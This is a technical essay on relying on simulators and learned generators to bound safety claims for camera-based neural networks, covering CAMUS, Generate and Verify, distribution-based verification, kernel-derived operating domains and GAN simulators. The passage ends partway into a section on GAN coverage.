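# Trusting simulators that set the operating domain in safety cases for learned systems

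## What a safety case has to cover, and why simulators are used to mark it out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers write them for nuclear power, aviation and automated vehicles. The argument holds only in the stated environment. For a system that steers by camera, stating the environment means describing every image the camera might deliver, which nobody knows how to do. One alternative is to use a simulator, a program that produces such images, and claim that the system behaves safely on everything the simulator can produce. This claim is exact enough to prove mathematically, but how well it applies to a real road depends on how good the simulator is.

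### Safety cases and operating domains

Safety cases spread as an alternative to rulebooks. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance once meant following product design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace this history and divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they are valid. They also note a long-standing criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

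*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building safety cases around machine-learned components. The top-level claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. In the guidance's driving example, a car is 50 metres from a crossing and its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. To make this measurable, the guidance requires that no box the detector draws around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. This requirement limits the size of the boxes precisely but doesn't specify what the crossing, the light and the people may look like. Simulators are used to define that scope.

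A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its developer claims it is safe. Standards for automated driving call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain, or ODD. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a vocabulary for describing an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, dust and smoke, illumination, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself).

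Real entries are short. California DMV (2026), the state's motor-vehicle department, publishes the domains it has approved, and this is what it listed for Mercedes-Benz on 5 November 2026:

| Condition | Approved for Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways and highways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego; Interstate 5; Interstate 15 between the Los Angeles area and Nevada |
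| Speed | 40 mph |
| Light | Daytime |
| Weather | "Sufficient", excluding flooded highways, heavy smoke, heavy dust, heavy fog and snowstorms |

A driver can read this and know roughly when to switch the system on, but it is of little use to an engineer who wants to prove something about the car's neural network. It doesn't specify when fog becomes heavy or how heavy fog changes the pixels. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs where the vehicle is deployed.

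### Why nobody can write down the images

Conventional safety engineering starts from a complete specification. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers have fully specified what each component must do and can check every refinement of the design against that specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 assessment of ISO 26262, raises the difficulty of specifying how to recognise a pedestrian. Rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and the rest has to come from examples, which is why engineers turned to machine learning for perception. The training examples cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification applies to a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set is finite.

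Some neural networks do not have this problem. Researchers have proved safety properties of a network that implements ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has a few inputs with plain meanings, such as the position of an intruding aircraft, so a requirement on them is easy to write as inequalities.

A camera image is a long list of brightness values, and any list of the right length is a legal input. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2<sup>256</sup> forms, about 10<sup>77</sup>, and nearly all of them are noise. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, write the resulting predicament as a formula with holes in it:

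$$\forall x \in\ ?,\quad \Phi?\,(f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ an image and $\Phi$ the safety property. Nobody can fill the first hole with "all images that contain a pedestrian", because there is no exact characterisation of how a pedestrian looks, even before accounting for weather, lighting and camera angle. The second hole is no easier to fill, because stating that the network found every pedestrian in $x$ requires already knowing where they are. A program that could work this out from the image without error would be the perfect detector that the engineers were trying to build.

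Most proofs about image networks have concerned only local robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to one particular image alters the network's answer. Such a proof is useful for that image, but it does not establish which images matter. This gap remains. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still describes the perception modules in its experiments, built on the object detector YOLO and the lane finder LaneNet, as fragile and without error specifications.

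### Simulators, engineered and learned

A simulator is a function $g$ that takes a configuration $s$ and returns an image $x = g(s)$. The configuration lists everything the simulator needs, such as the shape of the road, the number and positions of pedestrians, and the weather. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that in a realistic driving simulator it may contain thousands or millions of variables. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) studied a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking, and its basic configuration had only two variables, the car's distance from the line and its angle to the line.

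We can now fill in both missing parts of the formula. The set of images is everything $g$ returns as $s$ varies over its permitted range, and the correct answer for each image is part of the configuration that produced it.

Simulators come in three kinds, which differ in where the images come from. Engineered simulators use physics and computer graphics, usually in a game engine. They run fast and respond at once to what the vehicle does. According to *DecoupleGS* (2026), however, making large numbers of varied, detailed objects by hand is laborious, and hand-made materials and approximate physics make the images look different from real footage.

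Reconstructed simulators start from recordings of real drives. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the footage, and a developer can then move the cars or change the route and render what the camera would have seen. The results look like photographs, but they depend on what the recording vehicle captured. Waymo (2026) describes visual breakdowns when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports trouble with new objects and substantially new conditions. Both companies were introducing a learned alternative and had reason to stress the older method's defects. Still, *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025), a survey with no product to promote, also notes artefacts when the viewpoint leaves the recorded path.

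Learned simulators are generative models, which are trained on examples to produce new data resembling them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real data. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks. One compresses each image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from a sample from that distribution. Many generators take latent variables in addition to the configuration. These extra inputs stand for variation nobody has named, such as worn paint.

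The largest learned simulators for driving are world models, which predict how a scene evolves as the vehicle acts. NVIDIA trained one, OmniDreams, on about 21,000 hours of driving. It generates the next camera frames from the previous frames, a text description, and a schematic map of lanes and road users. It can produce storms, or a car with a mattress on its roof, without an artist modelling either. A game engine's developers can list the objects they put into it, but what a learned generator can produce depends on its training, and its developers have to discover it by experiment.

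### Sampling tests and defining a claim

Developers mostly use simulators to sample test cases. They pick configurations, run the system and count failures, much as they would on a test track, but faster and without endangering anyone. The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which are built around a safety case, provide for such virtual testing in validated environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

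Sampling yields statistics about the cases somebody tried. Girard-Satabin and colleagues recall a fatal crash in which a partially self-driving car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. An engineered simulator can render both, but a person or a search procedure would have had to combine them in the right driving situation, and human test designers are bad at thinking of such combinations in advance.

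The same simulator can serve a different purpose, which is to define the whole set over which the developer makes a claim:

$$\forall s \in S,\quad \Phi(s,\, f(g(s)))$$

This means that for every permitted configuration, the network's response to the simulated image satisfies the safety property. The claim covers every combination of truck and sky that the simulator can make, so nobody has to think of the white truck, provided that some configuration in $S$ produces it. Serrano and colleagues divide the range of distances and angles into small cells, each covering infinitely many images, and have a solver look for a proof that the network's error stays within bounds across the cell. They acknowledge that such a proof establishes correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is their generator.

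A defect in the simulator is more serious when the simulator defines the safety claim than when it only supplies test cases. A poor simulator used only for testing wastes effort and misleads people who read the results, but road tests may still correct their mistakes. If the simulator defines the claim, its defects become part of the claim, and a flawless proof can be about a set of images that no camera will ever produce.

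### Three sets that ought to match

The safety argument involves three sets. The declared domain consists of the conditions the developer has written down, as in the California table. The simulated set is everything the simulator can produce over its permitted configurations and latent variables. The service set is what the system meets in use. Regulators already compare the declared domain with service. *Investigating the Role of Simulation in the Approval Process of Automated Vehicles* (Hartmann, Bahn and colleagues, 2025) describes how German authorities first approve a vehicle together with its ODD, then separately approve the area where it will run, checking that the conditions there are compatible with the design. ISO calls the conditions a vehicle is expected to face in deployment the target operational domain, and warns that they may extend beyond the ODD. Wildfire smoke drifting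 over Interstate 5 would be one such condition for the Mercedes system, and the usual remedy is for the system to detect the smoke and hand over control or stop.

A gap is harder to notice when the simulated set leaves out conditions that the written ODD allows. The first generator that Serrano and colleagues built takes only distance and angle as inputs and learned from images of unbroken lines. Suppose a car whose lane-marking network was verified against that generator reaches a stretch where the paint has worn through. The car is on an approved highway in sunshine and still within the written ODD, but no setting of the two inputs produces the image now reaching the camera. The proof does not apply to that image, and nobody could tell this from the written ODD. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added a latent variable that captures breaks of varying width, but this does not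 cover skid marks unless the training images contained some.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the simulator can produce an image that the system will never encounter in service. For example, Waymo shows a scene from its world model in which snow covers a palm-lined street in a tropical city. This scene is harmless as a test case and may even be instructive, but it causes a problem for a claim about every configuration, because a single failure there would make the claim false. The developer must then either improve the system for a situation it will not face or exclude the configuration. Each exclusion requires a new judgement about what can happen in the world, which is the kind of judgement the simulator was supposed to replace.

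Even a perfect match between the sets would not be enough, because the generator could still pair configurations with the wrong images. For example, it could draw only realistic roads but place the lane marking 20 centimetres too far to the left. Each image could occur in service, so the generator would pass any check on the images alone, but a proof built on it would certify a network that misjudges distance by 20 centimetres. In a simulation that runs over time, the error can compound, because the system steers in response to each image and its steering determines the next.

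The US Department of Defense divides the checking of simulators into three jobs, and its definitions (DoD, 2024) are useful outside the military too. Verification means determining that a simulator accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. (In work on neural networks, "verification" usually means a mathematical proof that the network has some property.) Validation means determining how accurately the simulator represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose, so accreditation for comparing camera positions, for example, would not extend to bounding a safety claim. A learned generator has hardly any written specification to verify it against, so checking it depends mostly on validation. Validation is a matter of degree, since, as Hartmann and colleagues observe, modelled sensors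 always differ from real ones.

Anyone asked to accept a simulator as the boundary of a safety claim has to ask whether it can produce what the system will meet in its declared domain. They also have to ask whether the simulator responds correctly. For each configuration, it should return the image a real camera would have delivered, and when the system acts, the scene should change as the real world would. A further question is what happens when the vehicle meets something outside the simulated set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the general point that when a system is outside its intended domain, "we cannot guarantee its safety".

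## Using the simulator as the specification

In 2019, Girard-Satabin and colleagues at the French research bodies CEA and Inria proposed CAMUS (Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators). They published it with results at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. They aim to prove $\forall s \in S,\ \Phi(s, f(g(s)))$, which means that the network $f$ responds safely to the simulated image $g(s)$ for every permitted configuration $s$. This defines a pedestrian as any pattern of pixels that $g$ draws when the configuration contains a pedestrian, and the proof must cover all such patterns.

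CEA has since adopted this as a general position. CEA List's *Trusted AI* (2020), an announcement from the CEA institute behind the work, puts the simulator "at the heart of the validation process". Terrier (2023), who directs the institute's research programmes, goes further in *No Trust without regulation!* Terrier sorts AI applications by what engineers can formally prove about them. For a learned controller such as the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu, engineers can write a specification and check the network against it. Without a specification, they can only check that small disturbances do not change a network's answers. Terrier groups networks developed in simulation with ACAS Xu, because "the simulator itself can constitute the formal specification".

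### Separating perception from reasoning

CAMUS divides the network into a perception part $p$, which recovers the configuration from the image, and a reasoning part $r$, which decides what to do about it. Perfect perception would undo the simulator's work exactly:

$$\forall s \in S,\quad p(g(s)) = s$$

If the simulator drew a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, $p$ would report a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. A car can live with small errors, so the relaxed version only limits the distance between the true configuration and the recovered one:

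$$\forall s \in S,\quad \lVert s - p(g(s)) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The developer can also leave out parameters that don't matter for safety, such as image noise or decoration.

A second proof has to show that the reasoning part tolerates errors of this size. For every true configuration $s$ and every estimate $s'$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, the action $r(s')$ must be safe in $s$:

$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall s',\quad \lVert s - s' \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(s,\, r(s'))$$

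Together the two proofs establish the original claim, because $p$ always produces an estimate that $r$ can handle. A manufacturer could prove $p$ once and redo only the proof of $r$ for each country's traffic rules. The proof of $r$ is also easier, since $r$ takes a short list of numbers as input instead of an image. However, the split restricts how the system can be designed, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues concede that training perception and control together can be much more efficient. They compare the split to the coding rules for critical software, which ban some constructs to make programs safer.

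The bound on $p$ cannot hold in some ordinary scenes. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian. If the pedestrian moves a few metres but stays hidden, the configuration changes but the image does not, so $p$ must return the same estimate for both positions. That estimate can be within $\varepsilon$ of both only if the positions are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Girard-Satabin and colleagues remark that the relaxed version does not need a different image for every configuration, but this is true only when configurations that share an image are that close together. Otherwise the developer must stop requiring $p$ to report hidden pedestrians, and $r$ must drive safely without their positions as input.

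### What a neural network verifier does

A neural network verifier is a program for checking any of these formulas. It takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, and returns either a proof that the property holds for every input in the set or a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. Sometimes it runs out of time or precision and returns neither. Many verifiers search for a violation, so the good result is "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), which means that no violation exists.

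Some verifiers translate the network exactly into logic or numerical constraints. Most of the difficulty comes from neurons that switch between two behaviors, such as the common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative over the input set gives the verifier two cases, and $n$ of them can give $2^n$ combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so researchers expect the worst cases to take exponential time.

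Other verifiers calculate bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true outputs. For example, suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron will calculate that the output lies between −1 and 1, which is correct but too loose to prove that it stays below 0.6. If the verifier splits the input range in half and calculates bounds for each half separately, the output lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, and the proof succeeds. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how current tools calculate linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the input, and split the problem wherever those bounds are too loose to decide.

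Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition that uses standard file formats for networks and properties. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Girard-Satabin co-authored the report on the next round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, with Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues.

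### An obstacle in the danger zone

Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried CAMUS on a toy driving task. Their simulator is a Python script that takes the number and positions of obstacles and draws each one as a white pixel on a black square. The bottom half of the square is the danger zone. A small network with two hidden layers should output "change direction" if any obstacle is in the danger zone and "no change" otherwise. Its developer would want to prove that it never misses an obstacle in the zone and never raises a false alarm.

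The published results concern missed obstacles. The researchers gave the problem to four general-purpose logic solvers with a limit of one hour. Two of them, Z3 and CVC4, produced proofs:

| Image size | Images the simulator can make | Training images | Z3 | CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 461 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 × 5 | 2,672 | 500 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s |
| 7 × 7 | 19,650 | 500 | 434 s | No answer |

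The other two solvers, including CEA's own Colibri, did not solve the problem at any of the three sizes. At the largest size, training and testing together used about 5% of the possible images, while the proof covers all of them.

The proof does cover unseen images, but the example avoids the hard part of the problem. The researchers gave the solvers a handwritten constraint that every pixel is 0 or 1, instead of the Python script. This constraint allows every image the script can draw and many more. They could define an obstacle in the danger zone directly as a white pixel in the bottom half, but nobody can define a pedestrian that way. A computer could also have run all 19,650 images through the network one at a time. The times in the table are discouraging too, since Z3 needed over seven minutes for 49 pixels and a network with fewer than 40 hidden neurons.

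### Learning a simulator small enough to analyse

A verifier can't prove anything about $g(s)$ without a mathematical description of $g$, and a game engine is far too complicated to write out as a formula. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left describing $g$ to future work, and suggested that a special language for describing scenes and simulators might help.

In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small neural network, called a decoder, to imitate the simulator. Verifiers already accept neural networks as input, and the developer can connect the decoder to the perception network to form one longer network. For the lane-marking task, the combined network takes distance and angle as inputs and outputs an estimate of the distance. The image is only an intermediate layer, so the verifier searches over two inputs rather than 256 pixels.

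The researchers collected 10,000 labelled images from AirSim, a driving simulator, then cropped each one, turned it black and white and shrank it to 16 by 16 pixels. The decoder has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and a final layer that enlarges the result to full size. Its pictures scored 0.823 against the originals on structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1. This score was measured on the decoder's training images, so it doesn't show how well the decoder draws views it has not seen.

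The solver, called dReal, then worked through a grid of distances and angles cell by cell, and the researchers call the resulting chart a proof map. These are the results for unbroken lines and for the second experiment, which added breaks and a latent variable:

| | Unbroken line | Line with breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder inputs | Distance, angle | Distance, angle, one latent variable |
| Permitted error | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
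| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Proved correct | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| Counterexample found | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undecided | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

The researchers proved a smaller share of the cells in the second experiment, even though it allowed twice the error and covered only distances between 0.75 and 1 metre. They had also switched to a different perception network because the first could not handle the breaks, so the latent variable was not the only change. They also had to weaken the part of the system that learned the latent variable, because otherwise changing that variable could also change the view that distance and angle were meant to determine.

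The first proof map had 400 cells, 20 along each of two axes, and took 208 hours with up to five cells running at once. At the same resolution, five variables would need 3.2 million cells, and a realistic driving simulator has thousands of variables. Serrano and colleagues name scaling as the main drawback of their method.

### Putting a decoder in front of an existing network

*Generate and Verify* needs images with labels for distance and angle. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, dispense with the labels. Their method, distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV), trains a generative model on unlabelled images and attaches its decoder or generator to the front of the network under test. All the inputs are latent variables $z$. The verifier then considers every $z$ in a box:

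$$\forall z \in [-c, c]^d,\quad \Phi(f(g(z)))$$

Here $d$ is the number of latent variables. In training, each one roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so $c$ determines how much of the learned variation the claim covers. The right value of $c$ depends on $d$. With two latent variables, a box with $c = 3$ contains 99.5% of random draws. With 512, the number in the larger experiment, a box with the same $c$ contains only about a quarter of them, because a draw falls outside if any one of its 512 values does.

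The property no longer includes the configuration $s$, which limits what a developer can claim. Nobody knows the correct distance to the line in an image made from unlabelled latent variables, so the property can't require the network to estimate it correctly. Toledo and colleagues instead test whether the network's outputs are consistent with one another. One property for a classifier of clothing pictures is that any image it labels a sneaker must score higher as a sandal than as a shirt. For DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from 200 by 200 pixel images, one property is that the drone must not turn sharply when the network estimates a low probability of collision.

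The researchers compared three verifiers and four falsifiers on the clothing pictures. Falsifiers look for violations but cannot prove that none exist. Without the decoder, their counterexamples looked like random noise. To measure this, the researchers passed each counterexample through a separate, larger autoencoder and compared the output with the input, since an autoencoder reproduces unfamiliar images badly. Median similarity was under 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. One verifier, nnenum, also proved 25 problems with the decoder attached, in tests that ran each of 20 properties five times. To get these results, the researchers had to shrink the decoder to two latent variables and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons.

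The verifiers could not handle DroNet, which has over 475,000 neurons, so the researchers dropped them and ran one falsifier five times on each of ten properties. It found violations in all 50 runs on the bare network, in 28 runs with a variational autoencoder in front, and in 9 with a GAN in front. Six of the ten properties failed at least once with the autoencoder, and two did with the GAN.

The drone's network and the properties were the same throughout, so the choice of generator alone changed how safe the network appeared. This is a serious problem for using a generator to define a safety claim. The GAN may have left out realistic images on which DroNet fails, or the autoencoder may have produced blurred images that no camera would deliver. The counts don't show which explanation is right. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that proofs of this kind need further work to guarantee that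 the generator represents the real inputs faithfully.

### Latent variables with a meaning, and bounds on a renderer

A box of latent values is also hard to put into a safety case, because nobody can say which weather or lighting it contains. Akinwande and colleagues address this by training a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as the lighting. They record these quantities when they render each training image, so a range of latent values is a range of stated conditions. The latent variables only rescale and shift the brightness patterns in the image, so the geometry depends on the vehicle's state. They also build the generator almost entirely from operations that standard verifiers handle well. They use it to verify a braking controller over time, which is harder than checking single images, but their images are only 32 by 32 pixels and come from a driving simulator.

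Researchers can also analyse a complicated renderer directly. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) works with scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are coloured, partly transparent blobs that software fits to photographs of a real place. Given a range of camera positions, the program calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take. In one example, the camera slides 10 centimetres past a Lego bulldozer, and every view along the way lies between two calculated images. A moving camera can change which blob is in front, and a crude calculation would let several blobs be in front at once, which can turn a pixel an impossible white. The program avoids this by working out, for each pair of blobs, whether one hides the other. It handles scenes of more than 750,000 blobs. A follow-up with the same main title (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) passes such bounds on to neural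 networks to certify the networks.

A proof of this kind applies to the renderer itself, so there is no decoder to check for drawing errors. It covers only scenes that somebody has photographed and reconstructed. The bounds are also loose enough to include combinations of pixel values that the renderer would never produce, so a verifier may fail to prove a true property.

### Why the proof cannot vouch for the simulator

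Girard-Satabin and colleagues require a simulator's images to be realistic, because otherwise the network may learn the simulator's simplifications. The images must also be representative, covering the variety of cases the system has to handle. The researchers considered also requiring that the simulator $g$ be able to produce every possible image, but most of those images would be noise.

The method proves neither requirement. Its formula refers only to configurations, a simulator, a network and a property, not to a real camera. If a programmer replaced every pedestrian in $g$ with a stick figure and trained $f$ to avoid stick figures, a verifier could prove the claim just as rigorously, and probably faster. Narrowing the range of configurations $S$ also makes a proof easier, because it can remove counterexamples but cannot add any. A developer who needs a proof by a deadline therefore has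 an incentive to choose a crude simulator and a narrow range.

Shared training data can also hide errors. Serrano and colleagues trained the decoder and the perception network on the same 10,000 images. If none of those images had a tree's shadow across the line, the perception network would never have learned to cope with such shadows, and the decoder could not draw one that exposed the weakness. Evidence for realism and coverage has to come from comparing the simulator's images with real ones. Akinwande and colleagues instead compared theirs with held-out simulated frames, and they state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

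### The network's own domain

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to how people choose the conditions. Engineers describe an operating domain in terms that matter to human drivers, such as fog, rain and road layout. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and its errors may have little to do with weather. They show that the object detector YOLO labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. They expect that refining the human description will cover a few more cases at best and may create false confidence. They propose examining the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works, then protecting the wider system against the gaps in that domain, though they are unsure how feasible this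 is.

Engineers can do some of this interrogation with a proof map. The perception network in *Generate and Verify* failed when the car was close to the line at negative angles, and when it was about three metres away at positive ones. No expert would have written these exclusions into an operating domain in advance, but the map gives them as distances and angles that an engineer can act on. Ryan and McDermid warn that each retraining can move the gaps, and Serrano and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis on updated models to catch new failures. Each map takes 208 hours, which would be slow for a team that retrains every week.

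The search can only find failures in images that the simulator can generate. People chose distance and angle as the variables, and no combination of them produces the street art in Ryan and McDermid's example. DFV depends less on this choice because its latent variables come from the data, but people still chose which images to collect, and someone has to diagnose each counterexample. The cause may be a badly generated image rather than a fault in the network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that also puts generative models into specifications, treats such counterexamples as useful because they show where the generator needs more training data. A successful proof does not reveal these gaps. Counterexample search therefore addresses Ryan and McDermid's concern only within the simulated set.

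### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Another way to rely less on experts' lists is to calculate the operating domain from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point $x_i$ in a space of parameters such as altitude and speed. Around each point they place a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

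$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x - x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the kernel's width, which is larger where recorded points are close together. The kernels then combine into a single score:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition that scores 0.6 from each of two recorded points, and nothing from the rest, gets a combined score of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84$. A condition belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. The researchers use held-out recordings to set this threshold so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If they have examples that must stay outside, they shrink the nearby kernels until those examples score low enough.

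The researchers tested the kernel method on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains were known. More than 99% of the test points it accepted belonged to the domain. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like the recorded ones, it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. The usual alternative, drawing the smallest convex shape around all the data, accepts too many invalid points. On points from a region they had deliberately removed from the vertical system's domain, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55%, compared with 4.2% for the kernel method. The kernel method's error rate fell to 0.55% once the researchers supplied examples from that region.

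A domain built this way follows the combinations of conditions that occurred, whereas a rectangular range of simulator settings also includes combinations that may never arise. But Christensen and colleagues stress that it shows where the data are dense, not where the system is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. The method also needs parameters with names and values. For a camera-based system, it could help choose the permitted configurations $S$, but the developer would still need a simulator to turn them into images.

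## Generative adversarial networks as simulators

Researchers have used GANs to draw what a camera would see from a given position, to make a game engine's output look like photographs, and to generate driving scenes that respond to the steering wheel. The images can be convincing, but GAN training gives little assurance that they cover everything a real camera would see, or that each image matches the configuration it was generated from.

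### Training two networks against each other

The generator $g$ turns random latent variables $z$ into an image. The second network, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label or state $s$. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used one to imitate the camera of a taxiing aircraft, with the aircraft's position and heading as the state. Training lowers two quantities, called losses:

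$$\mathcal{L}_g = \mathbb{E}_{s,z}\bigl[\log(1 - D(g(s,z),\, s))\bigr]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\bigl[\log(1 - D(x,\, s))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{s,z}\bigl[\log D(g(s,z),\, s)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a real image and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. In each round of training, the software first adjusts the discriminator to lower $\mathcal{L}_D$, which pushes its scores towards 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones. It then adjusts the generator to lower $\mathcal{L}_g$, which pushes the scores of generated images back up. Because the discriminator is a neural network, the software can calculate how each pixel affects the score and use this to work out how to change the generator.

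Suppose the discriminator scores real images 0.9 and generated images 0.1. Then $\mathcal{L}_D$ is $\ln 0.1 + \ln 0.1 = -4.6$, and $\mathcal{L}_g$ is $\ln 0.9 = -0.1$. If the generator improves until every image scores 0.5, $\mathcal{L}_g$ falls to −0.7 and $\mathcal{L}_D$ rises to −1.4. The discriminator then does no better than guessing, which is the outcome training aims for.

As with any simulator, the state used to generate an image also serves as its correct label, provided that the image matches the state. Only the discriminator enforces this match during training. It receives the state along with the image, so it can give a low score to a realistic image that shows the wrong position. Any mismatch it fails to detect stays in the simulator.

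### Drawing, translating and driving

Katz and colleagues' GAN draws an image from a state, which gives a verifier the function $g$ it needs. Other GANs translate one image into another. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) turned sunny highway footage into scenes of snow and heavy rain, using frames from two YouTube videos as examples of bad weather. It gave the original and translated frames to three steering networks and counted the frames on which the steering angle changed by more than a set limit. This test does not require the correct angle, because the same road should call for about the same steering in any weather. With a limit of 10 degrees, snow produced 11,635 inconsistencies in one network, 4,839 in another and 334 in the third. These counts are meaningful only if the GAN did not change the shape of the road.

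*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) uses GANs to improve the images from an engineered simulator of Mars. The simulator takes a rover's position and orientation and produces a picture and a map that labels each pixel as rock, bedrock, soil or sand. One GAN, Pix2PixHD, was trained on real Mars photographs with matching label maps, and turns the simulator's map into a realistic image. Another, CycleGAN, translates the simulator's picture directly and doesn't need matching pairs for training. It trains one translator in each direction and penalises them when translating a picture and then translating it back doesn't return the original.

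The network under test labels Martian terrain and came out of a project with the European Space Agency. A search program varied the rover's position and orientation to find images that the network handled badly and that differed from those already found. One version of the search measured errors against the simulator's label map. Another compared the network's answers for an image and its mirror image, since at least one must be wrong if they disagree. The researchers then retrained the network with the images each search had found. These are the results with Pix2PixHD, where the score measures the overlap between predicted and true areas and 1 is perfect:

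| Images added in retraining | Median score on those images before retraining | Median score on real images afterwards | 5th percentile on real images afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| None, only more training on real images | – | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| From random rover positions | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| From the search using label maps | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| From the search using mirror images | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

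Both searches found harder images than random sampling did, and adding those images to the training data helped. But most of the improvement in the worst cases came from training longer on real photographs, which alone raised the 5th percentile from 0.01 to 0.17.

CycleGAN did about as well as Pix2PixHD in retraining, but Attaoui and Pastore warn that when the search chooses an orientation that brings a small rock into view, CycleGAN may leave the rock out. For a safety claim, that weakness matters more than the retraining result. The two researchers could not score the network's accuracy on CycleGAN's images because the images were not guaranteed to match the simulator's labels. They checked that both GANs led the search to the same kinds of terrain, but they did so by grouping the simulator's label maps, which would still show a rock that CycleGAN had omitted. *Search-based DNN Testing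 and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), an earlier paper on the method, recommends always adding a GAN to this kind of testing. That is reasonable advice for finding faults, but when the simulator defines the safety claim, the claim does not cover any rock that the GAN leaves out.

GANs have also generated whole drives, though larger world models now do this job. Kim, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *DriveGAN*, trained a simulator on data that included 160 hours of real driving. An encoder compresses the current frame into two codes, one for the overall look, such as the weather, and one for what is where in the scene. A second network takes these codes and the driver's action and predicts the next codes. The GAN's generator turns them into the next frame, which the encoder then takes as input. A user can change the weather, replace an object,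 or drive through a recorded scene again with different steering. The system learned from video and recorded actions alone, so its frames come without the pedestrian positions needed to check a safety property about pedestrians.

### Plausible images without full coverage

The generator's loss averages only over images that the generator produces. An unrealistic image raises the loss, but a real scene that the generator never produces does not appear in it.

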